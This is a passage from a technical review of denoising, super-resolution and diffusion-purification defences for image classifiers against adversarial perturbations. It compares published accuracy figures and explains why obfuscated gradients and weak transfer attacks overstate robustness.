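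| None | 2.04 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 9.99 |
| High-frequency suppression | 14.97 |
| Both | 19.05 |
| Both, combining models with different r | 19.75 |

The last entry came fifth, and the winner scored 20.13. Without adversarial training, lowering r steadily raised the competition score but lowered accuracy on clean images. The filter alone beat adversarial training here, but this doesn't show that it is the stronger defence, because the attackers could not aim at the frequencies it lets through. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency noise passed almost unhindered through defences that process the image before classification.

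### Why the best setting varies

The size of the attack has a strong effect on how much detail is worth keeping. If the details follow a Laplace distribution with average magnitude b, and the noise in each coefficient has size s, the share of details larger than their noise, and so worth keeping in terms of squared error, is

e^(−s/b)

Doubling the noise squares this share. If 16% were the best share at a budget of 8/255, the best share would be 2.6% at 16/255 and 40% at 4/255. Classifiers don't respond to squared error alone, so these figures only show how steeply the best share can change with the budget.

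Mustafa and colleagues kept the threshold fixed while changing the budget. They applied BayesShrink with σ = 0.04 to ImageNet photographs, without the super-resolution network that normally follows it. Each cell gives accuracy before and after denoising, for images that the classifier originally got right.

| Classifier | Clean | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 5/255 | FGSM, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 100% → 94.0% | 31.7% → 57.3% | 28.7% → 36.4% | 30.5% → 32.7% |
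| ResNet-50 | 100% → 92.7% | 12.2% → 41.4% | 7.0% → 12.7% | 6.1% → 8.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100% → 94.0% | 59.4% → 70.5% | 55.0% → 57.5% | 53.6% → 55.4% |

At a budget of 10/255, FGSM noise has a size of about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, which matches the denoiser's noise setting, σ. Yet denoising recovers only about 2 points of accuracy at this budget, compared with 11 to 29 points at 2/255, where σ is five times too large. Matching σ to the noise is therefore not enough to restore the right label. A larger attack pushes the image further into the wrong class, and the noise left after denoising can keep it there.

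The benefit of denoising also depends on the classifier. At 2/255, the same denoiser recovers 29 points for ResNet-50 but only 11 for Inception-ResNet-v2, which had lost much less to begin with. On clean images, all three classifiers lose 6 or 7 points from denoising.

The best amount of detail to keep can also differ between attacks at the same budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fixed the l2 norm of the noise at 6% of the image's and tested attackers who knew the classifier but not the denoiser. They found a "sweet spot" for κ at 4 against DeepFool, an l2 attack that steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. The next table compares their most detailed setting (five patches from a dictionary of 40,000) with a less detailed one (four patches from a dictionary of 10,000). They fine-tuned the classifiers on denoised images.

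| Task | Detail | Clean | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | More | 71.8% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | Less | 69.0% | 64.4% | 67.1% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | More | 94.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | Less | 93.2% | 89.7% | 91.7% |

Removing detail helped considerably against DeepFool and made no difference against FGSM. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points with 1,000 classes but only 0.8 with 50. Fewer classes take less detail to tell apart than a thousand, many of which are closely related, such as Indian and African elephants. Handwritten digits are even easier to tell apart, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues recommend keeping only 1% to 5% of the coefficients for them.

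The effect of denoising depends on the content of the images as well as the number of classes. On SVHN, the wavelet noise remover with k = 20 lowered clean accuracy only from 94.49% to 94.21%, while it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.16% to 51.49% for the AlexNet attacker. On CIFAR-10, k = 16 lowered clean accuracy by 4.66 points. Both datasets have ten classes and images of the same size, but a house number consists of a few strong strokes, which are the details that top-k selection keeps. The SVHN attacks used a budget of 4/255, half that used on CIFAR-10, so part of the higher robust accuracy is due to the weaker attacks.

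The percentage of detail coefficients to keep in small images may be wrong for large ones. If someone photographs the same object at 224 pixels wide instead of 32, the image has 49 times as many pixels, but its outlines are only about seven times as long. The share of coefficients needed for the outlines therefore falls to about a seventh, which would reduce 16% to 2.3%. Fine texture that only becomes visible at the higher resolution also needs coefficients, so the total share probably falls by less.

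The effect of a given k also depends on the number of wavelet levels. Two levels reduce a 32-by-32 image to an 8-by-8 approximation, which is barely recognisable, but they reduce a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56, which still shows most objects clearly. At the larger size, the denoiser can delete far more detail without ruining clean accuracy, but a larger part of the attack lies in the approximation, which the denoiser never changes. Five levels would reduce the larger image's approximation to 7 by 7, so the selection rule would apply to nearly all of the image and the noise.

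*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), which studies models that locate objects in a scene, also found that an intermediate number of levels worked best. The defence has to find a frequency band in which adversarial regions stand out, without destroying harmless regions. The paper settled on three levels and a threshold of 0.17 after trying different values.

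## Can discarded detail be restored, or a classifier trained to do without it?

AlexNet classifies 82.58% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 31.19% once Nayak and colleagues delete all the detail coefficients. There are two possible reasons for the loss. The deleted detail may have held information about the class that the approximation lacks, or the approximation may still hold enough information but look too different from the images AlexNet was trained on.

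Training a classifier to do without fine detail can make a large difference. Huang, Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on low-pass images, and it scored 27 points higher than their ordinary ResNet-18 on equally blurred test images.

A network that restores detail can only repair this second kind of loss, because it receives only the filtered image and has to infer the missing detail from what usually goes with such outlines. The inferred detail helps if it makes the image resemble those the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on filtered images could in principle get just as much from the filtered image directly. Restoring the image and retraining the classifier therefore both address the mismatch between the filtered image and the classifier's training data, and the choice between them is often practical. Nayak and colleagues, for example, can't retrain AlexNet because their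 defender doesn't have its weights.

### The regenerator network

The regenerator, the network that restores discarded detail, is a U-net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, using shortcuts to carry fine structure across. It takes the output of the wavelet noise remover and produces a full image for the classifier. It is trained on synthetic images, both clean and attacked, that have passed through the noise remover. Training needs gradients, which the target classifier doesn't provide, so it uses a ResNet-18 that was trained to imitate the target and then frozen.

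The regenerator learns from three losses with equal weight:

- The cosine loss compares the ResNet-18's output for the restored clean image with its output for the original.
- The KL loss compares the class probabilities for the restored attacked image with those for the restored clean image.
- The spatial loss adds up the absolute pixel differences between the original image and both restored versions.

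Nayak and colleagues trained regenerators on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of these losses, at k = 16. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack for the two attackers described earlier, whose substitute models now also imitated the regenerator.

| Losses | Clean | Attacker with AlexNet-half | Attacker with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regenerator | 77.92% | 34.02% | 21.34% |
| Cosine | 78.96% | 33.81% | 21.81% |
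| Spatial | 78.85% | 35.51% | 23.77% |
| Cosine and spatial | 79.75% | 34.64% | 23.59% |
| KL | 9.82% | 8.98% | 8.98% |
| Cosine and KL | 62.06% | 43.05% | 32.26% |
| KL and spatial | 65.94% | 46.14% | 38.26% |
| All three | 73.77% | 50.63% | 40.56% |

Together, the cosine and spatial losses reward restoration in the ordinary sense. They recover 1.8 of the 4.7 points of clean accuracy lost to the noise remover and hardly change robust accuracy.

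The KL loss is useless on its own, because a network can minimize it by turning every input into the same picture. Added to the other two losses, it raises robust accuracy by 16 points against the weaker attacker and 17 against the stronger one, but clean accuracy ends up 4 points lower than with no regenerator. Better detail should have raised clean accuracy. The KL loss instead trains the regenerator to make attacked and clean images get the same prediction. This is close to adversarial training, applied to the preprocessing network rather than the classifier, and it lowers clean accuracy as adversarial training usually does. So most of the regenerator's benefit comes from training on attacked images, and little comes from recovering the detail that the wavelet step removed. Training a regenerator the same way on unfiltered images would show how much the wavelet step still contributes.

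The regenerator also puts the defence clearly ahead of simpler ones. Against the AlexNet attacker, a method that drops and displaces pixels at random reached 24.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.79% on SVHN, slightly more than the noise remover alone (21.34% and 51.49%). With the regenerator, the defence reached 40.56% and 66.18%. On SVHN, this lowered clean accuracy from 94.21% to 90.91%.

These are all transfer attacks. PGD did more damage than AutoAttack, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 42.71% and 31.72%. The lower figures are the better estimate of the complete defence's robustness.

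### Super-resolution after wavelet denoising

Mustafa and colleagues denoise the image with BayesShrink, then restore detail with EDSR, a network trained on high-resolution photographs to double an image's width and height and fill in the finer structure. The classifier can accept the larger image because it averages its last feature maps over all positions.

The argument for super-resolution assumes that natural photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values (the manifold assumption). An attack moves an image off that surface, and a network that has learned to produce only real-looking photographs should move it back. As evidence, Mustafa and colleagues trained a detector that separates clean from attacked images with 99.6% accuracy, and it labelled about 91% of the super-resolved images as clean. Super-resolution has removed whatever cue the detector used,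 but this is weaker evidence than it looks because an image can look clean and still be misclassified.

They also measured the two steps separately. These results are for Inception-v3, on ImageNet photographs it originally classified correctly, with an attacker who knows the classifier and nothing about the defence:

| Attack | No defence | Denoising | Super-resolution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
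| None | 100% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 31.7% | 57.3% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 30.5% | 32.7% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Iterative FGSM, 16/255 | 11.4% | 76.4% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| DI²-FGSM, 16/255 | 1.4% | 18.3% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| The same with momentum | 0.6% | 5.8% | 27.1% | 31.7% |

DI²-FGSM computes its gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image, so its perturbations depend less on exact pixel positions. Super-resolution accounts for most of the improvement in every row, and denoising the image beforehand adds as much as 11 points.

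An experiment in the same paper suggests that super-resolution does not work by restoring detail. Mustafa and colleagues enlarged 1,000 images from a 2017 competition by simple interpolation, without denoising. The crudest version copies each pixel into a 2-by-2 block.

| Processing | Clean | FGSM, 2/255 | Iterative FGSM | C&W | DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
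| Copy each pixel | 94.9% | 74.2% | 86.4% | 82.5% | 36.0% |
| Copy, then shrink back | 93.5% | 25.9% | 45.9% | 44.4% | 5.8% |
| EDSR | 90.4% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.5% | 48.9% |

Copying pixels adds no detail and removes no noise, yet accuracy under iterative FGSM goes from 10.1% to 86.4%. The likely reason is scale. Doubling the size halves the frequency of every pattern as the classifier's filters meet it, so a perturbation tuned to those filters at the original size no longer fits them. Objects survive the change because the classifier has learned to recognise them at many sizes. When the picture shrinks back to its original size, most of the protection goes. (Copying pixels and then dropping the copies ought to return exactly the same image. The rise from 10.1% to 45.9% presumably comes from a small shift or rounding during resizing, which would mean that the perturbation was very fragile.)

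Accuracy against these attacks is 3 to 13 points higher with EDSR than with pixel copying, but accuracy on clean images is 4.5 points lower. Some of that extra protection may come from better detail, but most of the gain in both rows depends on the attacker having tuned the noise to a different image size. When attackers knew the denoiser and the super-resolution network, accuracy under iterative FGSM fell from 90.1% to 30.7%.

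### Diffusion purification: how much noise to add

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images in many small steps. To purify an image x, a defender first adds noise,

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. The model then runs its denoising steps back to a clean-looking image. The added noise is supposed to drown the perturbation, and the model invents new detail wherever the old detail drowned with it.

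This acts as both a threshold and a regenerator. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every coefficient of an orthonormal transform, so coefficients well above the noise level remain distinguishable and smaller ones are lost. Raising the noise level therefore keeps less of the input, just as lowering the retention rate does.

If an image obeys the 1/f² law, the noise level roughly determines which frequencies survive. The invented image from earlier has an energy of 6,400/f² per coefficient. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 has an energy of 400 per coefficient, which equals the image's energy at frequency 4. Doubling the standard deviation to 40 raises the noise energy to 1,600, which equals the image's energy at frequency 2. Each doubling of the standard deviation therefore halves the range of frequencies in which the image is stronger than the noise. A sharp edge can still survive outside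 that range because its energy is concentrated in a few large wavelet coefficients.

Pei and colleagues list accuracy at three noise settings for DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier by Nie and colleagues, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy rises and then falls as the noise increases, as it does when the retention rate increases.

| Noise setting | Clean | PGD |
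|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Raising the noise from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by only a point and raises accuracy under attack by nearly 8 points. At 0.4, the noise destroys so much of the picture that both accuracies fall.

### Keeping low-frequency amplitude and limiting phase

Pei and colleagues designed their purifier, FreqPure, to add that much noise without losing the parts of the image that the attack had left nearly intact. By their measurements, those are the low frequencies. At each denoising step, FreqPure does the following:

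1. Estimate the clean image from the current noisy one.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the estimate and of the attacked input, and separate amplitude from phase.
3. Within a set distance of zero frequency, replace the estimate's amplitudes with those of the attacked input.
4. Within a second set distance, force each phase of the estimate to lie within δ of the input's phase.
5. Transform back, and use the result to compute the next, slightly less noisy image.

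The phase has a looser constraint because the attack disturbs it at all frequencies. Copying the phase exactly would carry the perturbation into the purified image, but allowing a range of ±δ lets the model correct the phase slightly while keeping outlines roughly in place.

Pei and colleagues tested each constraint on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10, a ResNet with more channels per layer.

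| Constraint | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.79% | 71.68% |
| Amplitude | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| Phase | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Both | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Either constraint alone provides nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding the phase constraint to the amplitude constraint restores 3 points of clean accuracy and does not change accuracy under attack. The tests used 512 images, so a one-point difference is about five images and means little.

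Surprisingly, robustness improves when the purifier keeps more of the attacked input. The classifier wasn't retrained and the diffusion model is the same in every row, so one explanation is that the image is better preserved. Another is that the extra Fourier steps make the purifier harder to attack, and AutoAttack results alone can't rule that out.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack protocol. For the main results, Pei and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps and computed gradients through a substitute for the denoising process. They averaged each gradient over 20 random draws of the purifier's noise (expectation over transformation, or EOT). They also ran the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, with 100 steps.

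| Defence, WideResNet-28-10 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model listed | 88.54% | 65.93% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 56.84% | 63.60% |
| FreqPure | 92.19% | 59.39% | 77.35% |

FreqPure leads adversarial training by 14 points under AutoAttack, but PGD lowers its accuracy to 59.39%. A defence is only as robust as it is under the most damaging attack, so the fair comparison is FreqPure's 59.39% with adversarial training's 63.38%, which is 4 points higher. FreqPure does have higher clean accuracy, and it works with a classifier that somebody else trained. It scored 89.07% against a third attack, BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier changed nothing. At the same budget, FreqPure's accuracy thus ranges from 59% to 89%, depending on how well the attack's gradients account for the purifier.

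On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation bound of 4/255, FreqPure reached 71.88% accuracy on clean images and 59.77% under PGD, compared with 39.11% under PGD for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison. The attack ran for only 20 steps. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such purifiers are difficult to evaluate because accurate gradients are hard to compute quickly.

### Weighting the noise by magnitude

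MANI-Pure, by Huang and colleagues, combines FreqPure with the magnitude-weighted noise described earlier, using eight frequency bands. At the paper's balanced setting of γ = 1.8, if one band's average magnitude is a tenth of another's, its weight is about 63 times as large. The weights scale the noise pixel by pixel, so they change where in the picture the noise is strong, not which bands contain it.

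The main tests on CIFAR-10 used CLIP with a ViT-L/14 image encoder as the classifier. All attacks on CLIP described below had a budget of 8/255, and PGD and BPDA ran for 10 steps with 10 random draws per gradient.

| Parts used | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (DiffPure) | 86.52% | 85.55% |
| Weighted noise | 87.30% | 86.33% |
| FreqPure | 91.77% | 90.17% |
| Both (MANI-Pure) | 94.14% | 91.02% |

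The weighted noise alone adds 0.8 points, or four of the 512 test images, and FreqPure contributes most of the rest. In every row, accuracy under attack is 97% to 99% of clean accuracy. Since this PGD attack does almost no further harm after purification, the table mainly ranks the purifiers by how well they preserve the picture and can't show which of them removes a perturbation better.

Some results suggest that the attack was weak. MANI-Pure scored 92.19% under AutoAttack and 88.67% under BPDA, so BPDA, which ignores the purifier in its gradients, did more damage than PGD. When Pei and colleagues tested FreqPure, PGD lowered accuracy by 30 points more than BPDA did, as one would expect if PGD had usable gradients. Huang and colleagues justify using 10 steps by showing that accuracy barely changed with more, but that would also happen if every step followed a poor gradient.

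With the WideResNet-28-10, MANI-Pure scored 92.57% clean, 61.32% under PGD and 78.69% under AutoAttack. The paper compares the last two with 59.39% and 77.35% for FreqPure, exactly the figures Pei and colleagues published for 200-step PGD and their version of AutoAttack. If Huang and colleagues tested MANI-Pure under their usual 10-step protocol, the two sets of figures come from different attacks, and a 2-point lead doesn't show that MANI-Pure is more robust.

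(The pseudocode in both papers starts the denoising from pure noise instead of the noised input. Taken literally, this would discard the weighted noise before it had any effect. The text by Pei and colleagues describes starting from the noised input, so it is probably a slip.)

### Retraining the classifier on denoised images

*Trans-defense* applies both remedies and reports what each one adds. Its denoiser adds the attacked image's LH, HL and HH bands together without deleting any coefficients, enlarges the sum to the size of the image, and uses transformer blocks to extract features from both the sum and the image. Cross-attention then uses the image features to weight the wavelet features. The denoiser repeats this process on the LL band and on that band's own LL band, then combines the three scales into one output image. Training reduces the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output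 and the clean original.

After that, the denoiser stays fixed and the classifier trains again on attacked images that have passed through it. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Denoiser only | Denoiser and retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.71% | 84.06% |
| PGD | 74.81% | 83.29% |
| Iterative FGSM | 73.25% | 83.91% |
| FGSM with momentum | 68.75% | 83.95% |

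Without any defence, accuracy under FGSM with momentum was 1.31%. Against that attack, the denoiser adds 67 points and retraining adds another 15. Retraining may get the classifier used to denoised images or teach it to resist the noise that the denoiser missed, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Retraining on denoised *clean* images would produce only the first.

The attack budget was 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 13/255, and 0.15 in training. An accuracy of 83% at 0.05 would be extraordinary under a white-box attack, since the best adversarially trained model in the previous comparison keeps 63% at 8/255. From the paper's description, the attacks appear to have used the classifier's gradients and ignored the denoiser, which would explain the high accuracy. The paper reports no AutoAttack result, and the clean accuracy in its tables (92.11%) is for the undefended classifier,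 so it is unknown how much accuracy the defence loses on ordinary images.

Mustafa and colleagues tested retraining against white-box attacks and found far lower accuracy. They trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with clean images, FGSM images and super-resolved versions of the FGSM images. Under 10-step PGD with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), it scored 10.2%, compared with 7.8% after adversarial training without the super-resolved images and 6.0% after ordinary training. Adding the super-resolved images to adversarial training improved clean accuracy more, from 84.5% to 87.4%. They seem to have reduced the usual loss of clean accuracy, but the model remained easy to attack.

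### Training on the approximation alone

The most radical option is to delete all the detail and train a classifier on what is left. This removes the mismatch between training and test images, along with every perturbation in the detail bands.

Training a classifier without the detail coefficients does little to limit an attacker who knows about it, however. In a two-level Haar transform, each approximation coefficient depends only on the average of a 4-by-4 block of pixels. If the attacker adds ε to all 16 pixels, the average also moves by ε. The classifier now works on an 8-by-8 picture instead of a 32-by-32 one, but the attacker can still change every pixel of the smaller picture by up to ε. If the 16 pixels each move up or down by ε at random, their average typically moves by only ε/4, so the same classifier is much better protected against random noise.

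An attack tuned to a different model falls between these cases, which fits two results from earlier sections. The competition entry trained on low-pass images did well against attackers without access to it, while the low-pass model of Huang, Lin and colleagues kept only 0.05% accuracy when attacked directly with PGD.

### Discarding detail inside the network

*WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) leaves the input image unchanged and drops detail inside the classifier. A convolutional network repeatedly halves the size of its feature maps, usually by keeping the largest value in each small block or by computing only every second output. Both methods can turn high-frequency noise into low-frequency noise, an effect called aliasing. For example, if a row of values is 1, −1, 1, −1, keeping every second value gives 1, 1, and so does keeping the larger of each pair, so the highest-frequency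 pattern possible becomes a constant. A Haar low-pass filter gives (1 − 1)/√2 = 0 for each pair, which removes the pattern.

WaveCNet replaces each of these halving steps with a DWT that passes on only the LL band. Li and colleagues trained the modified networks from scratch on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 with a short, symmetric Cohen wavelet reached 71.62% accuracy on clean images, up from 69.76%.

They measured robustness mainly on photographs with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which are random corruptions, not attacks. The score is the model's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the three kinds of noise, so lower is better and 100 means the model does as badly as AlexNet.

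| ResNet-18 | Noise score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.97 |
| Ordinary network, wavelet-denoised input | 87.77 |
| Wavelets built in and trained | 80.38 |

Denoising the input, with one level of the DWT and a soft threshold of 0.1, improves the score by 1.2 points, while building the low-pass step into the network improves it by 8.6. The larger gain comes from learning with the filters in place. Retraining alone can't explain it, because the ordinary network also learned from the same clean photographs. It isn't just a by-product of higher clean accuracy either, because long Daubechies wavelets made the ResNet-18 more robust to noise while lowering its clean accuracy by up to a point. The comparison is a little unfair to input denoising, since Li and colleagues report only one threshold. The benefit also depends on the architecture. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, gained accuracy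 from the wavelets but hardly any resistance to noise.

Li and colleagues also report better robustness under six adversarial attacks. But fine detail in the image can still affect a network like this, because its first filters operate at full resolution. Suppose one of them subtracts each value's right-hand neighbour from it. The alternating row becomes 2, −2, 2, −2, and a ReLU unit turns that into 2, 0, 2, 0. The Haar low-pass filter now gives √2 for every pair, where it gave zero before. The fine pattern has entered the LL band as a constant signal, and an attacker can exploit this.

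## Does denoising still protect when the attacker knows about it?

Denoising usually protects much less against an attacker who knows about it, and some denoisers stop protecting. In its inventors' tests, where the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, pixel deflection with BayesShrink kept accuracy between 81.5% and 98% under three attacks. Accuracy was 0% against attackers who also took the defence into account.

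### Why an attack that ignores the denoiser does less damage

An attacker who knows about the denoiser can put the whole noise budget into the coefficients it keeps, instead of losing the part that falls in deleted ones. In the linear theory of sparsifying front ends, this can slightly more than double the attack's effect when 21% of the coefficients remain. The attacker can also use the approximation coefficients, which most wavelet denoisers leave unchanged and where low-frequency attacks work well.

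A denoiser can also hinder a gradient-based attack without making the classifier any safer. PGD follows the gradient, which describes only the effect of tiny changes. For example, hard thresholding at 20 sets a coefficient of 19 to 0. The output stays 0 if the coefficient rises to 19.5, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change this coefficient. But raising the coefficient by 2, to 21, raises the output from 0 to 21, and the gradient at 19 doesn't reflect this jump.

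*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* names three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients like this:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as they are with thresholding and rounding.
- Stochastic gradients differ from run to run because the defence is random, as pixel deflection is.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as the many steps of a diffusion purifier.

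The inputs that fool the classifier still exist in all three cases, and an approximate gradient is often enough to find them. A good denoiser returns nearly the image it received, so a change that would mislead the classifier when made to the denoised image usually also misleads it when made to the original. A denoiser that preserves clean images more faithfully therefore also makes the attacker's approximation more accurate.

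The same paper re-tested nine defences presented at a 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the budgets the original papers set. Four of the seven process the image before classification, and the table adds adversarial training for comparison. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows don't form a ranking.

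| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, or rebuilding from patches of clean images | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Replacing it with the nearest image a generator can make | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

The 55% accuracy overstates how robust the fourth defence is. In principle, the best attack reduces its accuracy to 0%, but that attack did not work in practice because the generator was imperfect.

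The paper also lists five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget still fail on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

Many researchers then began to treat passing this checklist as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass the test and still owe its apparent robustness to bad gradients. Their objection concerns defences that inject random noise into the network, but it applies equally to random denoisers. Failed attacks can't prove that a defence is robust, however many are tried, because a single successful one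 would refute it.

### The re-test of pixel deflection

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* presents its non-differentiable pixel swaps as an advantage because attackers can compute gradients through a smooth denoiser. The paper omits PGD from its tests on the grounds that PGD doesn't scale well to large images.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD on ImageNet photographs against the inventors' own code, using an approximate gradient for the swaps. Accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255, which is smaller than the budgets in the defence's original paper. When they aimed for a specific wrong label, they succeeded 97% of the time. Because the defence is random, they counted a success only if at least nine out of ten runs gave the chosen label.

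In the same note, they attacked a second denoiser, a trained network with no randomness and no hidden gradients. Plain PGD through the denoiser and classifier together also reduced accuracy to 0%, and it produced the chosen labels 100% of the time. So the random swaps and wavelet thresholding lowered the attacker's success at producing chosen labels by about three percentage points compared with this second denoiser.

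This test used soft thresholding combined with pixel swaps, so the exact figures may not hold for top-k selection. But top-k has the same two weaknesses. It changes most photographs only slightly, and it passes them to a classifier that has no robustness of its own.

Both defences had claimed white-box security, but only against an attacker who knew the classifier and not the defence. Athalye and Carlini call security against such an attacker "not useful". Carlini had helped to define this threat model a year earlier to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker. Athalye and Carlini argue that even a black-box attacker may know that a denoiser is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

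### An attacker who copies the wavelet noise remover

The attackers in the tests by Nayak and colleagues know more than that, because their substitute models imitate both the defence and the classifier. These are still transfer attacks, though, because the gradients come from a substitute, an ordinary network that need not reproduce how top-k selection behaves near its cut-off.

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the quality of the copy. The next table shows results for the complete defence on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 73.77%. Black Box Ripper, DFME and DFMS-HL are methods for copying a model without its training data.

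| Substitute | Copying method | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-half | Black Box Ripper | 42.71% | 50.63% |
| AlexNet | DFME | 42.49% | 55.04% |
| AlexNet | Black Box Ripper | 31.72% | 40.56% |
| AlexNet | DFMS-HL | 24.94% | 32.57% |
| ResNet-18 | Black Box Ripper | 21.93% | 29.48% |

The defence is the same in every row, but accuracy under PGD halves from the top row to the bottom. Nayak and colleagues say larger substitutes produce stronger attacks because they are more accurate copies, which give better gradients. They didn't combine their largest substitute with DFMS-HL, which produced the strongest attacks in their other tests, so a copying attacker may be able to push accuracy below 21.93%.

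An attacker with full access could run the same transfer attack, so white-box accuracy is at most 21.93% and could be far lower. These numbers therefore do not establish white-box robustness.

The protection also seems to depend on using both parts of the defence. Against the AlexNet substitute made with Black Box Ripper, accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.34% with the wavelet step alone, 22.40% with the regenerator alone and 40.56% with both. Adding the wavelet step may help because it removes noise that the regenerator misses, or simply because a longer pipeline is harder to copy. In the second case, an attacker with the real gradients would remove most of the gain.

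### Why AutoAttack did less damage than PGD

When the attacker uses Black Box Ripper against AlexNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 6 to 10 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. In a white-box test, accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack, because it was designed to catch cases in which plain PGD fails. The denoiser isn't the cause, since the gap also appears without any defence. In that case, accuracy with the AlexNet-half substitute is 11.65% under AutoAttack and 4.53% under PGD.

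One possible reason is that a stronger attack can fit the substitute too closely. The substitute and the target draw their boundaries between classes in slightly different places. Suppose the substitute labels a photograph of a cat as a dog once some score has shifted by 10, and the target does so once it has shifted by 15. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change may stop at 11, which changes only the substitute's label. A cruder attack that keeps pushing to 20 changes both labels. An attack can also exploit quirks that only the substitute has, and a more thorough search will find more of them.

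The other reason is that AutoAttack, in its standard form, leaves some images unchanged. It skips images that the model it is attacking already gets wrong, and it returns the original image if none of its attacks succeeds. That makes sense when the attacked model is the one being tested, but in a transfer test it means the target receives some images with no noise in them. If the copy misclassifies 20% of the clean test images and the target gets half of those right, the target's accuracy can't fall below 10%, however strong the attack.

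Nayak and colleagues don't discuss the gap or say how they ran AutoAttack, but their results fit the second explanation. The gap is about as large without the defence as with it, and it shrinks to 2 or 3 points on SVHN, where the digits are easier to classify and the copies are probably more accurate. Whatever the cause, PGD gives the more trustworthy figures in these tests, even though AutoAttack has a reputation as the harder test.

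### Purification and compression under better attacks

Diffusion purifiers have followed the same history, but more slowly. Pei and colleagues list results for several purifiers under three attacks on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255 and the same WideResNet-28-10 classifier. BPDA ignores the purifier when computing gradients, while PGD takes it into account.

| Purifier | Clean | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD |
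|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based model, a few steps | 85.66% | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 81.45% | 63.60% | 56.84% |
| Diffusion, noise schedule in stages | 90.16% | 88.40% | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| Diffusion, contrastive guidance | 91.41% | 85.51% | 77.08% | 49.22% |

Every purifier's accuracy drops from left to right, as FreqPure's does, and the ranking changes. Contrastive guidance beats DiffPure by 13 points under AutoAttack but loses by almost 8 under PGD, even though PGD ran for only half as many steps against contrastive guidance. Someone who saw only the AutoAttack results would therefore choose the less robust purifier.

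Even these PGD figures rely on approximate gradients. A diffusion purifier passes the image through a large network dozens of times, and an exact gradient normally requires the intermediate results of every pass, which is more than a graphics card can hold. *ADBM* (2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) compute exact gradients by recomputing those results as needed instead of storing them all, which takes more computing time. The later paper reports that exact gradients expose weaknesses that approximate ones missed. It also warns that researchers often control the purifier's randomness poorly, even though measured robustness can vary considerably between runs of the same purifier.

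*NADD* (2026) criticises two shortcuts in earlier tests of purifiers. Tests of one purifier withheld the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, which is unrealistic for a white-box attack. Other tests estimated gradients with the adjoint method, which uses less memory but can make a purifier look more robust than it is.

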